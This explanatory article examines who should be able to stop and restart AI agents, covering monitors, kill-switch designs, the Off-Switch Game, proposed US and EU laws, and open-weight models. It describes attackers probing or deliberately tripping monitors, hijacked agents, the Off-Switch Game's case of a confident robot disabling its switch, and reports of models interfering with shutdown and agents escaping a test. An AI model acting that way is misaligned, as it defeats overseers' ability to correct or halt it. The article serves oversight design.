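| Who or what triggers the stop | What it can see | How fast it can act | What a mistaken stop costs | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, such as a clerk | The task and its odd results, but few logs | Seconds if watching, hours if not | One agent's work until someone restarts it | An angry clerk halts payments before a deadline |
| Security staff | Logs from all the company's agents, but little about suppliers | Minutes when on duty | The work of one agent or a whole group | A thief with a staff account halts everything |
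| An automatic rule | Only what its monitor measures | Under a second after an alarm | Little each time, but false alarms can be frequent | An attacker sets off the alarm on purpose |
| The model provider | Requests from many customers, but not the bank's records | Seconds, once it decides to act | The work of every agent it cuts off | The provider puts pressure on a customer |
| Another agent | Messages and shared files | Seconds | The work of any agent it can stop | A hijacked agent halts healthy ones |
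| The agent itself | Its own conversation | Before its next tool call | Its own task | A forged invoice tells it to stop working |
| A government | Company reports and public incidents | Probably days or weeks | Every service that depends on the model | Officials punish a company they dislike |

A clerk may be the first to know that something is wrong, such as when a supplier phones about a strange email. A security analyst can see more agents but may not know whether that supplier is genuine. Each needs to be able to stop the agent without asking the other. The products from CrowdStrike and Okta rely on an administrator, so a clerk whose company uses them has to find one first.

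According to Axios, OpenAI now uses an AI monitor to alert staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and the responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. That can still be too slow, and OpenAI's goal is a fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face, but it built that monitoring after the attack, so a new incident would be a better test.

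An automatic rule is the fastest way to stop an agent, and the operator can set its threshold by weighing the disruption of a needless stop against the harm a stop would prevent. But attackers can study the rule. METR, a research nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. An attacker could also trigger a stop deliberately, for instance to halt a company's payments by sending it fifty invoices full of suspicious instructions.

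The model provider can cut off an agent without access to the operator's computers, and it may notice the same attack on several operators at once. But it receives only the text that passes through the model, so it can't tell, for example, whether a bank has accepted a payment. Suspending the whole account also halts the operator's other agents. An operator should find out beforehand how narrowly the provider can stop an agent and whom to call to restore access.

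Stop requests from agents need more caution. If a purchasing agent reports that the invoice agent is paying for goods nobody ordered, the report may be correct, or a forged document may have prompted it. The runtime could hold the disputed payment and let a person decide whether to stop the invoice agent. The invoice agent should also be able to stop itself when its instructions conflict. This has little downside, but a hijacked agent probably won't stop itself.

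### Many may stop, few may restart

A mistaken stop usually wastes time, while a mistaken restart can let the harm continue. This suggests many people should be able to stop an agent, but only a few should be able to restart it.

Suppose 20 employees can stop the invoice agent, and each has a 20% chance of noticing a particular fraud in time. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one of them does is:

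1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 99%

With only one employee, the chance of stopping the fraud would be 20%. If a forged invoice for €48,000 arrives once every three years, the other 19 employees prevent about €12,600 of losses a year. If each of them also makes one needless stop every two years, at €500 per stop, those stops cost €4,750 a year. The rule pays for itself here, although employees who all rely on the same dashboard would miss the same frauds.

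Cloudflare's *Emergency disconnect* applies the rule to software that connects employees' devices to a company network. A signal from any source disconnects the devices, and they reconnect only after every source reports normal operation. Boston Dynamics' robots work similarly. Any one of the listed computers can stop the motors, and the motors get power only when all of the computers allow it.

ZeroClaw lets more people stop an agent than restart it. Its February code requires a one-time password by default to lift a stop, but not to trigger one. Anyone who can run commands under the right account can stop the agent, and so can an agent with an unrestricted shell. To start again, that agent would still need the manager's phone or the secret used to generate the passwords. A clerk without a login on that computer can't use the stop command, so in practice the only people who can stop the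 agent may be two administrators.

Under ZeroClaw's default settings, an operator who turns on the emergency stop but not one-time passwords can halt the agent but can't resume it, because the resume command requires a code. To restart the agent, the operator has to edit the settings file, either to turn on one-time passwords or to remove the code requirement. Anyone else who can edit that file can restart the agent the same way.

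By default, the resume command lifts only the kill-all, so an operator can let the invoice agent file documents again while its payment tool stays frozen.

The rule is weaker where stopping an agent is dangerous. IT Brew points out that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that depend on it. If an agent adjusts the ventilation in a hospital, a sudden stop could hurt patients, so the people who can stop it need a safe alternative, such as manual control. The alternative is simple for the invoice agent, because a clerk can pay urgent invoices through the bank's website.

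### The risk of sabotage

Making an agent easy to stop also makes sabotage easy. An employee with a grudge could halt payments on the day they are due. An attacker with a stolen password could stop the agent that monitors the company's network and then break in.

A narrow scope limits the damage a malicious stop can do. An operator could match the scopes of MuleSoft's kill switch to people's jobs. A clerk might be allowed to stop only the accounts department's agent, while stopping the entire account might require someone from the security team. In IT Brew's article, Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, advises IT staff to divide agents into small groups, which would confine a malicious stop to one group.

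Named accounts and logs make a saboteur easier to identify. ZeroClaw's stop file records when it was last changed but not who changed it, and audit logging is off by default. Superform, which runs automated cryptocurrency vaults, keeps a better record when someone pauses one of its services, with the time, the account responsible and an optional reason. It is sensible to make the reason optional for a stop, because typing one wastes time in an emergency. Anyone restarting an agent should be required to give a reason, since they have time to write it.

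A log won't deter an outsider using a stolen account. Alerting a second person whenever anyone triggers a stop means that sabotage causes a short interruption instead of a lost day. This is safer than limiting how often each person can stop an agent, which could block a real emergency. Letting a stop expire after an hour would be worse than a limit, because the agent would resume with nobody watching.

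### Approval for more authority

The same asymmetry can apply to smaller changes in what an agent may do. Sato (2026) proposes in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* that software may recommend giving an agent more authority, but a person must approve every increase. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is not an agreed standard, expires in March 2027, and reports no experiments.

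Sato scores each agent from 0 to 1 on five questions:

- Does its stated confidence match its results?
- Does it ask for help at the right moments?
- Does it finish its tasks?
- Does it avoid actions that it later has to reverse?
- Does it adapt after a refusal?

A new agent starts at 0.5 on each of five scores. The software recommends moving it up one level, out of three, if every score has reached its threshold, is based on at least 20 sessions and isn't declining, and the agent has gone 30 days without a strongly negative event. A person must then review the evidence and approve or refuse the move, and the operator can't turn this requirement off. In AgentCap, by contrast, an agent that isn't yet isolated regains its access automatically after enough clean outcomes.

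One exception weakens Sato's rule. An operator can write access rules that depend on an agent's trust scores, so the agent can gain access to sensitive data as soon as its scores are high enough. That access has to stay within the permission a person originally granted, but nobody approves the change when it happens. For example, the invoice agent could gain access to the payroll files after a month of good scores.

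The draft also contradicts itself about reducing an agent's authority. Its introduction lets operators automate reductions after strongly negative behaviour, but a later section allows automation only at the lowest of three levels of urgency and requires a person's approval at the other two. Under the later rule, software could reduce an agent's authority overnight for a minor decline, but the response to a serious violation would have to wait until someone was available to approve it. The introduction's rule is better because a person can review an automatic reduction the next morning and reverse it.

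The scoring could also discourage an agent from asking for help. Under Sato's default, a request that a person approves in under 30 seconds counts as trivial and slightly lowers the agent's score. But a hurried manager may approve a dangerous payment in three seconds, and the agent would then lose points even though it was right to ask.

### A lost phone or an absent manager

If only one phone can generate the code for a restart, losing that phone prolongs the stop. Since ZeroClaw creates a new secret if none exists, an administrator could presumably delete the old secret, restart the program and set up a new phone. An intruder with the same access could do this too.

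A spare phone avoids that shortcut. The company can set it up with the same secret as the first phone, lock it in a safe, and require two people to be present when it is taken out. Both phones produce identical codes, so the company also needs a written record of who used the spare. It should practise restarting an agent with the spare before it needs to.

The person who approves restarts may also be ill, asleep or on holiday. Suppose a company names three people, each of whom is available 80% of the time and would wrongly approve an unsafe restart 20% of the time. If their availability and their mistakes are independent, different rules give these results:

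| Rule for a restart | Chance that enough people are available | Chance that an unsafe restart gets through if all three are asked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Any two of the three | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.8% |

Requiring two of the three to approve is a reasonable compromise for the invoice agent. If any one of them can approve, an impatient employee can keep asking until somebody agrees. If all three must approve, about half of the requests to restart the agent fail. Real approvers' mistakes aren't fully independent, so the second approval adds less than the table suggests. The rule also prevents a single administrator from extorting the company by refusing to restart its agents.

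When too few people are available, the agent should stay stopped. Sato's draft similarly ends the session if nobody answers an urgent approval request. But it also counts the missed request as a strongly negative event for the agent, so a manager's holiday can block the agent's promotion for 30 days. The operator should instead record an unanswered request as a staffing problem.

Expiring credentials make restarting an agent a routine decision. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, a cybersecurity company, recommends them in IT Brew's article so that agents don't run forever. If the invoice agent's access ends every Friday, the manager has to decide each week whether to renew it, which is useful only if the manager looks at the agent's record first.

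### The off-switch game

All these arrangements restrict the agent from outside. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead examines when a rational agent would have a reason to leave its own off switch working. An agent with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, normally has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't achieve the goal after being switched off.

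The game has one robot and one human. The robot tries to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It moves first and can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.

Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. If the human is fully informed and rational, the three options have these average values:

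- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to the human is best because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot loses nothing by its own standard when the human switches it off, because the human does so only when the action would have done harm.

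### When the human errs or the agent is certain

The result changes if the human makes mistakes. Let *e* be the chance that the human makes the wrong choice, whether the action is good or bad:

value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−20) = 6 − 14*e*

Above an error rate of about 43%, deferring is worth less than 0, so the robot does better by switching itself off. Real reviewers tend to err in one direction. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of bad actions. If a reviewer stops bad actions at that rate and allows every good one, deferring is worth about −0.9.

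A robot that expects an action to go well can do something more dangerous than defer to the human: it can bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch. Suppose the action has a 0.9 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.1 chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 on average, and deferring is worth 9 − 11*e*, where *e* is the human's error rate. If the human errs more than about 18% of the time, the robot does better by bypassing the human.

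Certainty leaves the robot no margin for human error. If the robot is sure the action is worth +10, acting is worth 10, while deferring is worth 10 multiplied by the chance that the human allows it. Even a 1% chance of a mistaken stop makes bypassing the human better by the robot's estimate. An invoice agent fully convinced by a forged document would have a reason to bypass the one manager who could correct it.

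Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think an agent should always defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because it knows it has to drive safely and the child can't judge how well it does so. They give a formula for the balance when the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

advantage of deferring = *σ*² × *k* − |*μ*| × *c*

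Here *k* measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's true value, and *c* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The advantage grows when the robot is more uncertain or the human judges better. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), covers any pattern of belief and human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. It argues that the bell curve and the original model of human error are usually unrealistic.

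Making an agent as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would ask about everything and do little useful work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss grows when the agent has more actions to choose from. The game also covers only one decision, in which the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, gather more evidence and then decide for itself.

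The game gives operators a good reason to let people who can judge the action stop the agent, and to show those people the facts they need. It doesn't justify relying on the agent's cooperation, because nothing guarantees that a language model chooses its actions this way. In some laboratory tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

### Laws and bills

Governments are also deciding who should hold the switch. These are the main European and American texts:

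| Text | Status | Who decides on a stop | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | In law, with its duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | The people assigned to oversee the system | The same people |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | In committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | The AI company |
| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | Fast-track attempt blocked on 16 September 2026 | The AI company | The AI company |
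| Frontier Act, US House | Introduced in July 2026 | The commerce secretary, if the risk is imminent and catastrophic | The AI company |

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the European Union classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Their makers must design them so that a person can oversee them and bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. The organisation using the system chooses that person. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Paying invoices isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the invoice agent.

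The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a government the power to stop AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It would require a company to be able to stop its model from running, cut off individual users and shut the model down. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company offers the system to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. It wouldn't cover the invoice agent's operator but might cover the provider of the agent's model.

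The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, before ordering a stop. Such incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor. They also include a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that last category could cover a hijacked invoice agent that pays a single fraudster.

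The order must be proportionate, so the Secretary could begin by restricting one capability. The company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, save the model and its records, and warn users where possible. Refusing could cost up to $20 million a day. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would not get direct access to the company's servers or its own shutdown control.

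Government action under this bill could come late. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to trace it to its own agents. The bill also exempts events during structured testing. The attack began in a security evaluation, so a company could argue that the exemption applies even though the agents had left the test environment.

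The bill is much clearer about stopping a model than about restarting it. It sets no expiry date for a stop order and no procedure for lifting one once the company has fixed the problem. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. These two options and a required report to Congress offer some protection against abuse, but all of them come after the stop. An order that halted a widely used model by mistake could disrupt thousands of businesses for days. A better bill would require officials to review each order at fixed intervals and state what the company must do to end it.

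The Senate bill leaves companies in control of the kill switch. On 16 September its sponsor, the Republican John Kennedy, asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports his argument that a broad requirement could cover search engines and medical software, raising the question of whether doctors would need a kill switch for drug prescription tools. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a delay.

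The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development. Major action on any of the bills was unlikely soon, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), because the House was about to break until after the midterm elections. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists Lieu and Moran's bill as still in committee.

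### Copies outside the provider's reach

Even a perfect law of this kind would leave some agents running. A trained model is stored as a large set of numbers called weights. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, every request passes through those servers and the company can refuse it. If it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy without connecting to the company, so the company cannot shut it off.

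An invoice agent that uses such a copy would keep working even after the model's developer had shut down every server. Only the operator, or whoever runs the computers for it, could stop the agent. The House bill could cover another large company that sells access to the copy, if that company met the revenue threshold, but not a small firm that runs the copy for its own invoices. The Secretary would have to consider how companies release their weights when updating the definitions each year, but a new definition wouldn't remove files that thousands of people have already downloaded. In August, Lieu argued for the bill by citing hacks by closed-weight models, which their providers can stop (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill*, 2026).

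Stolen weights create the same gap. The House bill counts it as a loss of control if a model gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but stopping the original model does not stop a copy running on somebody else's computer.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with valid authorisation, according to Axios. The licence issuer could then stop even an unauthorised copy of an agent by refusing to renew the licence for the chips it runs on. The think tank says that existing versions of this technology need to be made harder to circumvent, and that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate. Chips already in use without the mechanism would keep running. The issuer could also switch off other people's computers, so the choice of issuer would be at least as contentious as the choice of who holds a kill switch.
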